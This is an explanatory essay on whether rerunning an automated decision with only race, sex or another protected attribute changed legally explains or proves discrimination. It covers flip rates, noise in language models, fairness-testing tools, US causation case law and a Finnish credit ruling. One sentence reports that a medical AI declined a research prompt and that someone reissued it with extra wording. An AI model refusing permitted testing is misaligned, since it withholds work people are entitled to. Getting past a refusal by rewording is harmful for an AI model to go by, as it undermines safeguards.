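# Changing Only the Protected Attribute: When a Test of Inputs Is a Legally Sufficient Explanation of an Automated Decision

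## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

Banks, employers and public agencies use computer systems to decide, or help decide, who gets a loan, a job interview or a benefit. The law in the United States and in Europe forbids them to base many of these decisions on certain characteristics, such as race, sex and age, which lawyers call protected attributes. A person whom the system turns down can rarely tell whether one of these attributes mattered. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the example of a bank's customer, who cannot see whether the bank's system refuses a disproportionate share of women. Even the experts who built the system may not know how it will behave in use. One way to check whether a protected attribute mattered is a perturbation test, which runs the system again on the same application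 with only that attribute changed and compares the outputs. If the final decision changes, and not just a score behind it, the change is called a flip. The test needs only black-box access, which means the tester can submit inputs and read outputs but does not need to see the code, the model's learned weights or the training data.

The claim that such a test can satisfy the law comes from *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017). Its example is a loan dispute over whether race played an inappropriate role. An examiner queries the system with the applicant's original inputs, then with the same inputs and a different race. If the outcomes differ, one might reasonably argue that race played a role in the decision. If that role was inappropriate, this is "a legally sufficient explanation". The company may then look for the underlying cause, such as bad training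 data, but according to the paper, the law does not require it to.

The wording differs between versions of the paper. One version uses gender throughout. Another begins with a question about race but switches midway to the conclusion that gender played a role. The logic of the test is the same for both attributes, but US employment law allows employers, in rare cases, to treat sex as a genuine requirement of a job and never allows this for race.

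That difference matters because the claim is conditional. Rerunning the system can show that the outcome depends on race, but whether that dependence is inappropriate is a legal judgment that more queries can't settle. That judgment can also change. The working group used race in college admissions as its example of an attribute with both proper and improper uses, and in 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions. *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* (Banks et al., 2026) describes the Court's growing embrace of colour-blindness, roughly the view that the law should permit no distinctions by race, as a threat even to voluntary efforts to make AI racially fair.

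### The premises of the 2017 argument

The paper grew out of more than a dozen meetings of legal scholars, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, most of them at Harvard. According to the Berkman Klein Center's announcement, *Designing Artificial Intelligence to Explain Itself*, it was part of a joint initiative with the MIT Media Lab on the ethics and governance of AI. The European Union had recently debated a "right to explanation" while drafting the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its main privacy law. Critics feared that such a right would stifle innovation, expose trade secrets and make systems less accurate. In response, the working group examined what the law requires of an explanation and argued that it requires rather little.

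The working group starts by distinguishing explanation from transparency. It sees no more reason to ask for the flow of bits through a machine than to ask a loan officer which neurons fired. It defines an explanation as a description, intelligible to people, of how a decision-maker got from a particular set of inputs to a particular conclusion. The explanation should let an observer tell how far a given input was "determinative or influential" on the output. Race, for example, might take ten points off an applicant's credit score without pushing the score below the cut-off, in which case it influenced the score but did not determine the decision.

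An explanation that follows this principle should answer at least one of three questions:

- What were the main factors in the decision? A list of factors, ideally in order of weight, lets an observer check that a court considered a child's interests in a custody case, or that race stayed out of a criminal prosecution.
- Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision? The answer helps most where a decision-maker holds information that it may use for some purposes and not for others.
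- Why did two similar-looking cases get different decisions, or two different-looking cases the same one? A bank may treat income as decisive, but it should not do so for one applicant and ignore income for the next.

A perturbation test shows whether changing one factor would have changed the decision for one applicant. It does not rank the main factors or compare one real applicant with another. It counts as an explanation only because the working group requires an answer to "at least one" of its questions.

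The paper then turns the legal idea into two technical properties. A local explanation accounts for a single decision, not the whole system. Probing the same lending system might show that one applicant's refusal depended most on past payments and another's on low income. Counterfactual faithfulness means that the explanation must still hold when the facts change. If a bank tells an applicant that her income was too low, and the figure turns out to be a bookkeeping error, she will expect to get the loan once the bank corrects it. The requirement covers only similar cases, so an explanation of how a doctor treated a frail, elderly patient need not apply to a young one.

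In the working group's notation, the system takes an input x and produces a prediction ŷ. A separate explanation system supplies a simple rule that takes x and produces ỹ, and the rule is faithful if ỹ ≈ ŷ for x and for inputs near it. A perturbation test does not need the simple rule, because it runs the changed input through the original system. It therefore shows exactly how the system responds to the change the examiner made, but not how it would respond to any other change.

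The remaining premise is that AI systems should, for the present, meet the standard of explanation that the law now sets for humans. A lower standard would let decision-makers use software to avoid explaining their decisions, and a higher one would make developers pay for explanations that are not legally necessary. Doshi-Velez and colleagues acknowledge that people and machines differ in what they can explain. A doctor can give reasons months later without having planned to, although people's accounts of their own reasons are notoriously unreliable. An AI system can do so only if its designers arranged to store its inputs and keep the means to rerun it. If they did, the rerun is exact and is not affected by forgetting or social pressure. Nobody can rerun a loan officer's decision with only the applicant's race changed, so in this respect the test gives better evidence than the law has ever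 had about people.

That advantage also makes the premise open to attack. If the law requires no more of humans partly because they cannot supply more, the human standard is a weak reason to require no more of machines. *Stretching Human Laws* (2022) raises a related objection about hiring under Title VII, the US statute on employment discrimination. It argues that laws written to regulate human behaviour may fit machines badly, and may even harm the people they exist to protect. The preferable way to handle race from a machine-learning standpoint appears to violate the statute. As a compromise, the paper proposes giving a system access to race during training but not when it makes decisions.

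Others arrived at the same question by different routes. A few months before the Harvard paper, Fortune (2017) gave the example of a credit system that takes two inputs, the applicant's race and her ratio of debt to income, and approves loans only for white applicants. The approvals alone don't show whether the system uses race, because if the white applicants also had lower debt ratios, a lender looking only at debt would produce the same pattern. Changing one input while holding the other fixed distinguishes the two lenders. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) likewise proposes asking, for any job candidate, how the decision would have differed if some feature of the candidate had been different. But it also proposes examining the training data and the exact objective that the algorithm maximised, which black-box access does not reveal. So one can accept the Harvard group's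 question but disagree about where the inquiry should stop.

### Fixing the attribute or searching for a change

The perturbation test is closely related to, and easily confused with, the counterfactual explanations of Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017). Their paper, *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, also sets out to explain decisions without disclosing a system's internals, and the two papers cite each other. A counterfactual explanation identifies which changes to the input would have produced a different decision. In the standard example, a refused borrower learns that she earned £30,000 and would have got the loan with £45,000.

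The method starts from the result and works backwards. Take a trained model f, a person's data x and a desired output y′. The computer looks for new data x′ that minimise

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

and raises the weight λ step by step until f(x′) comes close enough to y′. The term d measures how far the new data lie from the real ones. The authors recommend adding up the change in each feature, divided by that feature's typical spread in the population, because this measure tends to leave most features alone and so gives short explanations. Nobody tells the search which feature to alter. It may settle on income, on age, on race or on several at once, whichever combination is nearest.

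One of their experiments shows how such a search can change a person's race. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and law school entrance exam scores, using data known to produce models biased against black students. Then they asked what would have to change for each of five students to get an average prediction. The first attempts gave race meaningless fractional and negative values, so they restricted it to 0 or 1. With the recommended distance measure, the explanations changed only the exam score for the three white students, but changed both the score and race for the two black students. One of the black students had an exam score of 28 and a prediction well below average. The nearest alternative with an average prediction was a white student with a score of 33.5.

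A perturbation test on the same student would have kept the exam score at 28, changed only race and reported the new prediction. The counterfactual explanation doesn't give that prediction, because it changes the score and race together. Wachter and colleagues point out that if the nearest counterfactual changes a person's race, that person's treatment depends on race, but a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant. The search may have found a smaller change to some other feature. A test that chooses the attribute in advance at least shows whether changing it affects the prediction. Wachter and colleagues add in a footnote that a protected attribute's influence does not by itself prove illegal discrimination, since something may justify its use. The Harvard group expressed the same condition with the word "inappropriate".

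The two methods also serve different people. Wachter and colleagues want to help the person affected by a decision understand it, contest it and do better next time. A borrower can try to earn more, but if she learns that another race would have got her the loan, she can only take that finding to a lawyer or a regulator.

### Treatment, impact and proxies

How a lawyer can use a perturbation test depends on the kind of discrimination at issue. Disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of a protected attribute; the nearest equivalent in European law is direct discrimination. The test targets this kind of discrimination because it changes only the protected attribute in an application and checks whether the decision changes.

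Disparate impact means that a neutral rule harms one protected group more than others without sufficient justification. The US Supreme Court recognised it in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), holding that good intent does not redeem hiring tests that work as "built-in headwinds" for minority groups and are unrelated to ability to do the job (quoted in the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Disparate Impact in AI Accountability Sources*). The nearest European equivalent is indirect discrimination. An employer whose system rejects a disproportionate number of applicants of one ethnicity may be committing it, unless the employer has an objective and reasonable justification. The evidence for either comes from comparing groups, not from rerunning one person's application. For that reason the Leadership Conference, a coalition of US civil rights groups, argues in *When Machines Discriminate*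 (2026) that disparate impact law matters more as secret or very complex models make differences in treatment hard to discover. Conversely, the Harvard group notes that statistics can reveal that a system is biased but cannot assign blame for a particular decision.

In the legal literature, *Big Data and Discrimination* distinguishes approaches that focus on the inputs of a decision, the process that led to a disparity, and the disparity in outcomes. The perturbation test focuses on inputs, which makes it vulnerable to proxies, inputs that are not themselves protected but carry information about a protected attribute. MIT Technology Review's *New research aims to solve the problem of AI bias* (2017) gives the examples of education and home address, from which a lending model can learn much of what it would have learned from race. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020) warns that AI will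 produce new and counterintuitive proxies that may escape detection. The Harvard group also knew that a system can still reconstruct a protected attribute after it is removed.

### Two meanings of "legally sufficient"

The central phrase in the 2017 claim can mean that a test result is enough to prove discrimination, or that it is enough to satisfy a duty to explain. A duty to explain is a legal obligation to tell a person the reasons for a decision about them, or the logic behind it.

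According to Doshi-Velez and colleagues, a claimant in the US must usually produce some evidence of intentional bias before the defendant has to offer a competing explanation, although in jury selection, employment and housing, statistics about outcomes can be enough to shift that burden. If a decision flips when only the protected attribute is changed, the claimant could offer that as evidence. To be legally sufficient, though, the flip must be enough for a finding that the defendant broke the law.

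The law can require an explanation even when no one has accused the decision-maker of wrongdoing. Under US credit law, a lender that refuses an application must give the applicant a statement of specific reasons. The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), a circular from the US consumer finance regulator, quotes the rule that the statement must "indicate the principal reason(s)" and that telling applicants they failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. In Europe, the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In 2017, Wachter and colleagues interpreted this as less than a right to have an individual decision explained. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on the question in 2025.

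A test result can be useful evidence about discrimination without explaining the decision. Suppose a lender refuses a black applicant, reruns the application with the race changed to white, and gets another refusal. The lender may want to show that result to a court, but it doesn't tell the applicant why she was refused. If the lender truthfully tells her that her income was too low, that may satisfy credit law, but it leaves open whether a white applicant with the same income would have been accepted. Even if changing the race reversed the decision, which would be much stronger evidence, the test would identify only one of the factors the decision depended on.

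*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) observes that counterfactual explanations and the principal reasons that US credit law requires both present some features as most relevant and withhold others. It argues that this choice is far more subjective than it looks. In a perturbation test the choice is at least visible, because somebody makes it before the test begins. But that person already suspects discrimination, whereas most people who are refused want to know the reason.

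The loan passage uses the language of the duty to explain, but its example is a discrimination case. In the working group's own outline of a lawsuit, the claimant presents evidence of a wrongful decision, and the defendant must then give an innocent explanation or concede the error. A finding that race played an inappropriate role is hardly an innocent explanation, since it is what the claimant is trying to prove. The passage is most plausible as a statement about proof, because a court that knows a lender improperly used race does not also need to know how the model came to use it. As a statement about the duty to explain, it would hold only if the law accepted a yes or no about one attribute as the reason for a decision.

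## How is the test run, and what does it measure?

In the simplest case, an examiner has a refused application, the system that refused it, and one protected attribute to check. The procedure has five steps.

1. Recover the application exactly as the system received it, and the version of the model that made the decision.
2. Run the application again unchanged. If the original score and decision do not come back, either the record is incomplete or the output is partly random, and the examiner has to find out which before going on.
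3. Change the protected attribute and nothing else.
4. Run the changed application through the same version with the same settings.
5. Compare the two scores and the two decisions.

The test compares f(x, a) with f(x, a′), where f is the model's score, a is the applicant's value of the protected attribute, a′ is the changed value and x is the rest of the application. If the lender approves scores of at least c, a flip occurs when only one of the two scores reaches c. *Fairness Invariants* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses the same form for software that returns only a favourable or an unfavourable decision. The notation assumes that the model takes the attribute as a separate input and that x can stay the same when a changes. Neither assumption always holds. The second fails, for example, when the tool that Akash and colleagues built changes an applicant's sex and also has to change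 "husband" to "wife".

Holding everything else fixed can be difficult. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) describe a pilot in which they gave a medical AI four patient cases under several demographic descriptions. Two results looked like effects of the description, but the team discarded both after finding that the prompts also differed in other ways. After the AI declined a first request, someone had reissued the prescribing prompt for the reference patient with extra wording.

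### A 15-point deduction

Suppose a lender approves applicants at 600 points, and its model deducts 15 points from everyone in group B. An examiner reruns three group B applications, changing only the group to A.

| Score as group B | Score as group A | Decision as group B | Decision as group A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 560 | 575 | refused | refused |
| 590 | 605 | refused | approved |
| 640 | 655 | approved | approved |

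Group membership influenced all three scores but determined only one decision. The applicant at 560 was too far below the cutoff to be approved in either group, and the applicant at 640 got her loan anyway. But if the lender also sets interest rates by score, the missing 15 points cost her money, and an examiner who recorded only approvals and refusals would miss that.

To test the whole system, the examiner can rerun many applications and report the flip rate, which is the share of decisions that change. Here the decision changes for applicants scoring from 585 to 599. If 40 of 1,000 group B applicants fall in that band, the flip rate is 4%, although the attribute lowered all 1,000 scores. If 120 of next year's 1,000 applicants fall in the band, the rate triples although the model has not changed. The average change in score would be 15 points in both years, which is a good reason to report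 it alongside the flip rate. Neither figure settles an individual case, because the decision for the applicant at 590 changes however low the overall flip rate is.

The result also depends on which applications the examiner reruns. Group A applicants who score from 600 to 614 are approved but would be refused if the examiner changed their group to B, so a test that reruns only refused applications misses them.

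*Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) defines a flip rate called the "causal discrimination score". It is the fraction of all possible inputs, including those that match no actual applicant, for which changing only the chosen characteristics can change the decision. One such change is enough, so an attribute with five possible values gives each input four chances to flip. The paper also allows the score to be calculated over a narrower set, such as a bank's actual customers, and the two rates can differ widely.

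The test compares pairs of inputs that differ only in the protected attribute, because approval rates can hide a difference in treatment. For example, a lender could approve a random 30% of one racial group and the 30% of another group with the most savings. The approval rates would be equal, but the lender would be applying a different rule to each group.

### When the same application gets different answers

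The loan model above always gives the same application the same score, but large language models usually don't, because they pick each word partly at random, to a degree set by a parameter called temperature. Running such a model once for each value of the attribute proves little, since the decision might have changed on a second run of the original application.

Bellibatlu and colleagues measured how often a clinical agent's actions change when its input does not. The agent is a language model that works through triage, tests and prescribing in turn. They ran sixteen invented patient cases ten times each and compared every pair of runs of the same case on six yes-or-no actions. The action differed in 8.7% of comparisons. Across six models from five vendors, this "instability floor" ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

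What the test measures in such a system is a difference between two probabilities. Let p be the chance of approval with the applicant's real attribute and p′ the chance with the changed one. If the examiner runs each version once, the chance that the two decisions disagree is

p(1 − p′) + p′(1 − p) = ½[2p(1 − p) + 2p′(1 − p′)] + (p′ − p)²

The first term on the right-hand side is the noise baseline, the rate at which each version disagrees with itself, averaged over the two. The second is the square of the attribute's effect, so a small effect barely raises the flip rate. For example, if an applicant has a 50% chance of approval as a member of group B and 60% as a member of group A, her paired runs disagree 50% of the time. Noise alone would produce 49%, so a handicap of ten percentage points adds only one point to the flip rate.

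A flip rate no higher than the noise is therefore poor evidence of equal treatment. It can even be lower than the noise when the attribute has a real effect. If changing the attribute raises the chance of approval from 80% to 90%, a run of the original and a run of the changed version disagree 26% of the time, while two runs of the original disagree 32% of the time. For this reason, Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend measuring the baseline under both values of the attribute.

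For a single applicant, it is better to run each version many times and compare the approval rates. If the true rates are 50% and 60%, ten runs of each version leave a margin of error of about 43 percentage points on the difference. Two hundred runs of each reduce it to about 10 points, and 800 to about 5. An audit of many applicants can use one run per version and count how many decisions flip in each direction, but this doesn't measure the effect on any one applicant.

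The examiner also cannot use an average baseline from the rest of the system. In the main model that Bellibatlu and colleagues tested, 75 of the 96 combinations of case and action gave the same result in all ten runs, so all the noise came from the other 21. The average of 8.7% is too high for most decisions and much too low for the contested ones, where a small effect from a protected attribute would matter most.

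An examiner can control some of the randomness. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) gave both versions of each case the same seed, the number that starts the sequence of random draws, and still reported how often the models' answers changed on resampling. An examiner can also set the temperature to zero, which makes a model choose the most likely word each time. This removed all disagreement between repeated answers in three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own machine. A model hosted by an outside company still gave inconsistent answers in 2.3% of comparisons.

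If the deployed system samples at random, though, a test at temperature zero does not examine the system as deployed. If the system makes its yes-or-no choice in one step, a change in the chance of approval from 49% to 51% always flips the decision at temperature zero, while a change from 60% to 90% does not show up. Repeated runs at the deployed setting are slower but describe the system that the applicant faced. They can show how the protected attribute affects her chances of approval, but usually cannot show that the particular refusal she received would have been an approval if the attribute had been different.

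### Attributes that matter only in combination

A model may use a protected attribute for some applicants and ignore it for others. If the lender's model deducted the 15 points only from group B applicants under 25, changing the group on a 40-year-old's application would not change the score.

The effects of two protected attributes can also combine. Suppose the model deducts 10 points for being a woman and 10 for being in group B, and a woman in group B scores 585. Changing only her sex or only her group raises her score to 595, which is still a refusal. Changing both raises it to 605, an approval. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part I)* (2025) warns that a system can pass the test for each of two attributes separately and fail it for the pair. With a deterministic model, a tester who tries every combination of inputs will catch this, because a man in group B with the same application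 scores 595 and is approved when only his group changes. A tester who reruns only the applications on file may miss it, because they may not include such a man.

It is hard to guess which combinations of features matter. Du and Chen (2025), in *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing*, examined a neural network trained on US census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. The effect of age depended heavily on marital status and hardly at all on education. In a German credit dataset with many of the same features, the effect of age depended on different ones.

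### Searching for flips automatically

Because nobody can check every combination by hand, software engineers have built tools that look for flips. Galhotra and colleagues released an early one, Themis, in 2017. The user supplies the system and a description of valid inputs. Themis generates an input at random, tries the other values of the chosen attributes, and records whether the decision changes. It stops when the estimated flip rate is precise enough. After r inputs with an observed rate p, the margin of error is

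z√(p(1 − p)/r)

where z is about 1.96 for 95% confidence. Pinning down the lender's 4% flip rate to within one percentage point would take nearly 1,500 inputs.

Themis also tests groups of attributes. Allowing more attributes to change can never lower the score, so Themis saves work by skipping any group that contains a smaller one already over the user's threshold. For the same reason, a higher score for a group does not by itself show that its attributes interact. In an income model designed to avoid discrimination by gender, changing gender alone flipped the decision for 11.2% of inputs, while allowing gender, race and marital status to change flipped it for 77.2%. The Themis paper presents this as discrimination hidden within subgroups. But race alone flipped 36.6% and marital status alone 36.1%, and the three separate figures add up to more than 77.2%, so the total could arise without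 any interaction. Gender and race together flipped 52.5%, which is 4.7 points more than their separate figures combined, but the paper allowed a sampling error of up to five points, so the excess may not reflect a real interaction.

Random sampling estimates how common flips are but easily misses rare ones, because the datasets that Du and Chen used allow between 9.2 million and 4 quadrillion distinct inputs. Later tools therefore start with a pair of inputs that differ only in the protected attribute, change the other features of both in the same way, and move towards pairs that the model treats differently. Du and Chen's tool, CausalFT, also estimates from the training data which other feature the protected attribute affects most, and keeps that feature varied during the search. It improved existing search tools in 1,209 of 1,296 trials. But it does this by relaxing the definition of a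 discriminatory pair, so that the two inputs may also differ in that second feature. Such a pair may still help a developer find faults, but a court would have to ask which of the two features, such as age or marital status, changed the result.

Some tools test a model other than the deployed system. *FairLint-DL* (2026) presents a code editor extension that trains its own neural network on the developer's dataset, then uses the network's gradients to search for discriminatory inputs. Once it has stored a trained model, it returns results within 12 seconds. These results can warn a developer early that the data are likely to produce a discriminatory model, but they are not evidence of how a lender's deployed model treated a particular applicant.

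Akash and colleagues also describe which kinds of inputs produce flips. Their tool, Remi, labels each pair of inputs as treated alike or differently, then trains a decision tree to find simple rules that separate the two groups. In a simulated hiring program, Remi generated 30,000 applicants, found 2,250 whose outcome changed with ethnicity, and produced 97 rules that covered 98% of these cases. One rule picked out applicants from middle-ranked colleges with roughly 12 to 15 years' experience. Such rules are more useful to an employer than a count alone, because the employer can send the applicants they identify to a human reviewer.

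The example also shows that the result can depend heavily on what the tester changes along with ethnicity. The hiring program uses only college rank and experience, and never receives the applicant's ethnicity. But in the simulation ethnicity affects college rank, so Remi adjusts the rank when it changes ethnicity. A test that changed ethnicity but held the rank fixed would have found no flips among the same 30,000 people.

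All of these searches can show that a system treats some possible applicants differently. They cannot measure the flip rate unless they sample applicants representatively, because a tool designed to find flips will find more of them than random sampling would. The applicants it finds may not be real people, so a claimant still needs a rerun of her own application.

### Measuring an explanation against the model

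Doshi-Velez and colleagues proposed a separate explanation system that produces simple rules. An examiner can also test these rules by counting how often they agree with the model, including when only race changes. This count measures the rules' fidelity, so a regulator could require faithful explanations for a certain proportion of decisions, or only in certain settings, and let a company use more complicated logic in the few cases that need it. Doshi-Velez and colleagues also foresaw an industry specialising in such explanation systems.

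The 15-point example shows a weakness of using an overall fidelity percentage. Suppose the explanation system, given only group B's decisions, produces the rule that the lender approves anyone with at least 615 points before deductions. The rule predicts all 1,000 group B decisions correctly. When the examiner reruns the same applications as group A, the rule is wrong only for the 40 people whose decisions flip. Its fidelity over the 2,000 runs is 98%, even though it omits group membership. To catch this omission, the examiner would have to measure fidelity separately on the runs that change the protected attribute and look at the individual failures, which the working group's scheme allows.

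### What has to be on file

Rerunning the test requires stored records, but Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that deleting them is often seen as an advantage because it saves storage and protects privacy. For the loan model, the lender must keep the application as the model received it, including any credit bureau figures obtained that day, along with the model version, the code that prepared the data, the cut-off in use at the time and the applicant's protected attribute. The working group argues that the law must allow companies to collect protected attributes for testing but bar them from using the data for anything else.

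Testing a language model requires a longer record. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Parziale, Catolino and colleagues, 2025) adapts an international standard for software testing to fairness tests. Its test case specifies the prompt, the conversation before it, the model version, the temperature, whether the model runs locally or through a provider's interface, and the score that counts as a pass. Such details can affect the response more than the patient or applicant does. Young and Matthews found that the same reference patient, a white man, received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and how they ran it.

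Companies that rent a model may be unable to recover the version they used, because the provider can update it without changing its name. Bellibatlu and colleagues could not independently confirm the identity of two of the models they had tested. An examiner needs the right version and settings to estimate the probabilities, but with them can do so by repeated runs, even if the original output never reappears. *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026), a study of systems that advise on individual students, argues that any random variation makes later audits unreliable, but that claim is too strong for this kind of test.

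Existing record-keeping rules cover only part of what a rerun needs. The CFPB's *§ 1002.12 Record retention* requires US lenders to keep consumer credit applications and information about the applicant for 25 months, and allows them to keep data on attributes they are forbidden to use in the decision. Rules in force since October 2025 require California employers to keep automated-decision data for at least four years, according to the California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025). An application on file is of little use for a rerun if the lender or employer has since replaced the model.

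The EU AI Act's *Article 12* will require high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed this requirement to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The logs must help to identify risks and monitor the system. But the article expressly lists input data only for certain biometric systems, and even then only the data that led to a match. A lender could therefore arguably comply without keeping what an examiner needs to rerun a refused application.

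Missing records can still hurt the company in court. Doshi-Velez and colleagues cite US precedents in which courts drew inferences against the party that could have supplied the information, or held that party liable for unreasonable record-keeping.

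## If the outcome changes, has unlawful discrimination been shown?

Suppose the records are complete and changing only the applicant's race or sex turns the refusal into an approval. This result is strong evidence of causation, which every claim of disparate treatment or direct discrimination requires, but it does not establish the rest of the claim. In the United States, the claimant must also prove intent. Courts in the UK and the EU do not require proof of motive, so the same result brings a claimant closer to proving discrimination there.

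### Changing one thing at a time

The test's closest match in legal doctrine is the US Supreme Court's decision in *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020). The Court ruled that an employer who fires someone for being gay or transgender violates Title VII, which forbids employers to discriminate against a person "because of" race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It read "because of" as requiring a but-for cause, a factor without which the outcome would have been different. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the majority that a court should look for such a cause by changing "one thing at a time" to "see if the outcome changes", which is literally what a perturbation test does.

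An outcome can have several but-for causes. If one driver runs a red light and the other fails to signal a turn, both caused the crash. Likewise, sex need only be one of the causes of a refusal. Suppose an employer screens job applicants with the earlier scoring model, which deducts 15 points from everyone in group B, and sets a pass mark of 600. An applicant who scores 590 after the deduction might have passed with another year's experience, but that is no defence, because she would also have passed, with 605, without the deduction.

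In *Bostock*, the Court relied on two older cases in which it had rejected other defences. In *Phillips v. Martin Marietta* (1971), a company refused to hire women with young children but hired men with children of the same age. The company pointed out that it favoured women overall, but this did not persuade the Court. A model that marks down only some women is therefore no safer than one that marks down all of them. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), an employer made women pay more into the pension fund because women on average live longer. The statistic was true and nobody accused the employer of hostility, but the policy failed the "simple test" of whether an individual woman would have been treated the same regardless of her sex. *Manhart* matters for machine learning because a trained model typically uses an attribute to improve its predictions. An employer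 covered by Title VII cannot answer a flip by showing that the model is more accurate when it is given the applicant's sex.

The judges in *Bostock* disagreed about what to hold fixed. The majority compared a man attracted to men with a woman attracted to men, and an employer who fires only the man has treated him worse because of his sex. Justice Samuel Alito objected in dissent that this comparison changes two things, sex and sexual orientation. An examiner faces the same choice. Suppose a man's job application mentions his husband. Changing only the applicant's sex produces a woman with a husband, and a system biased against gay people will now accept the application. If the examiner also changes "husband" to "wife", to keep the applicant gay, the system will refuse both versions and the test will find nothing. After *Bostock*, a US examiner testing for sex discrimination should leave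 the husband alone. (Some philosophers doubt that anyone can change only a person's sex or race, which is a deeper objection.)

### When only the score changes

An applicant who scored 560 points after the deduction would have scored 575 without it and still failed. Whether she has a claim depends on the statute.

Two of the main US statutes give no remedy to a claimant who cannot prove that the protected attribute was a but-for cause of the decision. In *Gross v. FBL Financial Services* (2009), the Supreme Court held that a worker who sues under the federal age discrimination law must prove that age was a but-for cause. In *Comcast v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020), it applied the same standard to section 1981, an 1866 law that guarantees people of all races equal rights in making contracts. According to the National Law Review's *‘But-For’ Causation Under Bostock*,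 the claimant carries that burden throughout a section 1981 lawsuit.

Title VII is more generous because Congress amended it in 1991. A claimant can now win by showing that a protected attribute was a "motivating factor" in the employer's decision, even if other factors would have produced the same result. But if the employer proves that it would have made the same decision anyway, the court cannot award damages or order the employer to hire her. It can only declare that the employer broke the law, order it to stop, and make it pay her legal fees. The rerun that scores this applicant at 575 shows that the attribute counted against her, but it also gives the employer the proof it needs to limit what she can recover.

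In *Babb v. Wilkie* (2020), the Supreme Court clarified the causation standard for age claims by federal employees (OCWR, 2020). It used an almost identical scoring rule as an example, in which an employer takes five points off every candidate over 40. A 55-year-old's score falls from 85 to 80, and she loses a promotion to a 35-year-old who scored 90. She would have lost it even without the deduction. The Court said that this still violates the federal-sector provision, which requires decisions "free from any discrimination" based on age. She could ask for an order changing the procedure, but not for the promotion or back pay.

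The table shows the result of applying each standard to the two applicants, assuming that the deduction is for an attribute the statute covers and that the claimant can prove everything except causation.

| Law | Causation standard | 590 points (decision flips) | 560 points (only the score moves) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII | But-for cause or motivating factor | Damages or the job | Declaration, order to stop, legal fees |
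| Section 1981 | But-for cause | Damages | No claim |
| Age law, private employers | But-for cause | Back pay or the job | No claim |
| Age law, federal employers | Age affected the process | Back pay or the job | Order to change the process |

A job applicant who passes with 640 points has nothing to sue over unless the employer also uses scores to set pay or rank candidates. But a borrower with that score could complain if the missing points raised her interest rate, because US credit law forbids discrimination in any aspect of a credit transaction.

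The but-for test can also fail when two attributes work together. *Not the Standard You're Looking For*, an essay in the Virginia Law Review, questions whether but-for causation is the right standard for discrimination law. The woman in group B scored 585 after losing 10 points for her sex and 10 for her group. Changing either attribute alone raises her score to 595, which is still too low, so a court that changed one attribute at a time would find that neither caused her refusal, although together they did. She could rely on the motivating-factor standard, or sue specifically as a woman in group B. Some US courts have accepted claims of that kind from black women since *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association* (1980).

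When a system's decisions are partly random, it is hard to prove that the protected attribute caused a particular refusal. Suppose a language model approves an applicant 50% of the time as a member of group B and 60% of the time as a member of group A. It would refuse about 50 of 100 identical applications from group B, and about 40 if they came from group A. If being in group B never helps, the attribute accounts for ten of the 50 refusals. The chance that it caused any one of them is then 20%, far below the "more likely than not" standard that civil courts require. To meet that standard, the refusal rate for group B would have to be more than double the rate for group A. Some US courts use the same doubling rule to decide whether a chemical caused a particular person's illness. The motivating-factor standard suits such systems better, because the claimant need not show that they would have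 been approved as a member of group A.

### The Finnish credit decision

In July 2015, a Finnish-speaking man in his thirties from a sparsely populated area tried to buy building materials online on credit, but the finance company Svea Ekonomi refused him. AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* reports that the company first said it did not have to justify the decision, then said it had relied on a statistical credit score. He had no record of missed payments, and the company had not asked about his income. The score was based on his place of residence, sex, age and mother tongue. The system awarded points according to how often people in each group had bad credit records, so men got fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers got fewer than Swedish speakers.

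He would have received the credit had he been a woman or a Swedish speaker. Sargeant and Magnusson (2024), in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, add that being at least 51 would also have been enough. Changing any one of these three attributes would therefore have reversed the decision, just as correcting either driver's mistake would have prevented the collision in the *Bostock* example. Because the system awarded points by group, anyone with the scoring rules could work this out by arithmetic.

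Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal ruled against the company in decision 216/2017, which EDPB's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* dates to 21 March 2018. The tribunal found direct discrimination on several grounds at once and banned the practice. Equinet's *Algorithms in credit scoring* (2021) reports that the company faced a €100,000 fine if it did not change its policy within six months. The company announced an appeal but did not file one.

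The flips did not end the tribunal's inquiry. Finland's Non-Discrimination Act, in Finlex's translation, allows different treatment that rests on legislation, has an acceptable objective and uses proportionate means. The tribunal accepted that checking creditworthiness is a legitimate aim. But it held that this means assessing the applicant's own income, assets and credit history, and that a lender may not decide solely on how other people with similar characteristics behave. It then took the attributes one by one, as Sargeant and Magnusson describe:

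- EU law already barred the use of sex as an actuarial factor in financial services.
- Scoring people by first language amounted in practice to segregation along ethnic lines.
- The company had not shown that living in a certain area indicated anything about one resident's ability to repay.
- Age had no justification here, although it might be legitimate in assessing young applicants.

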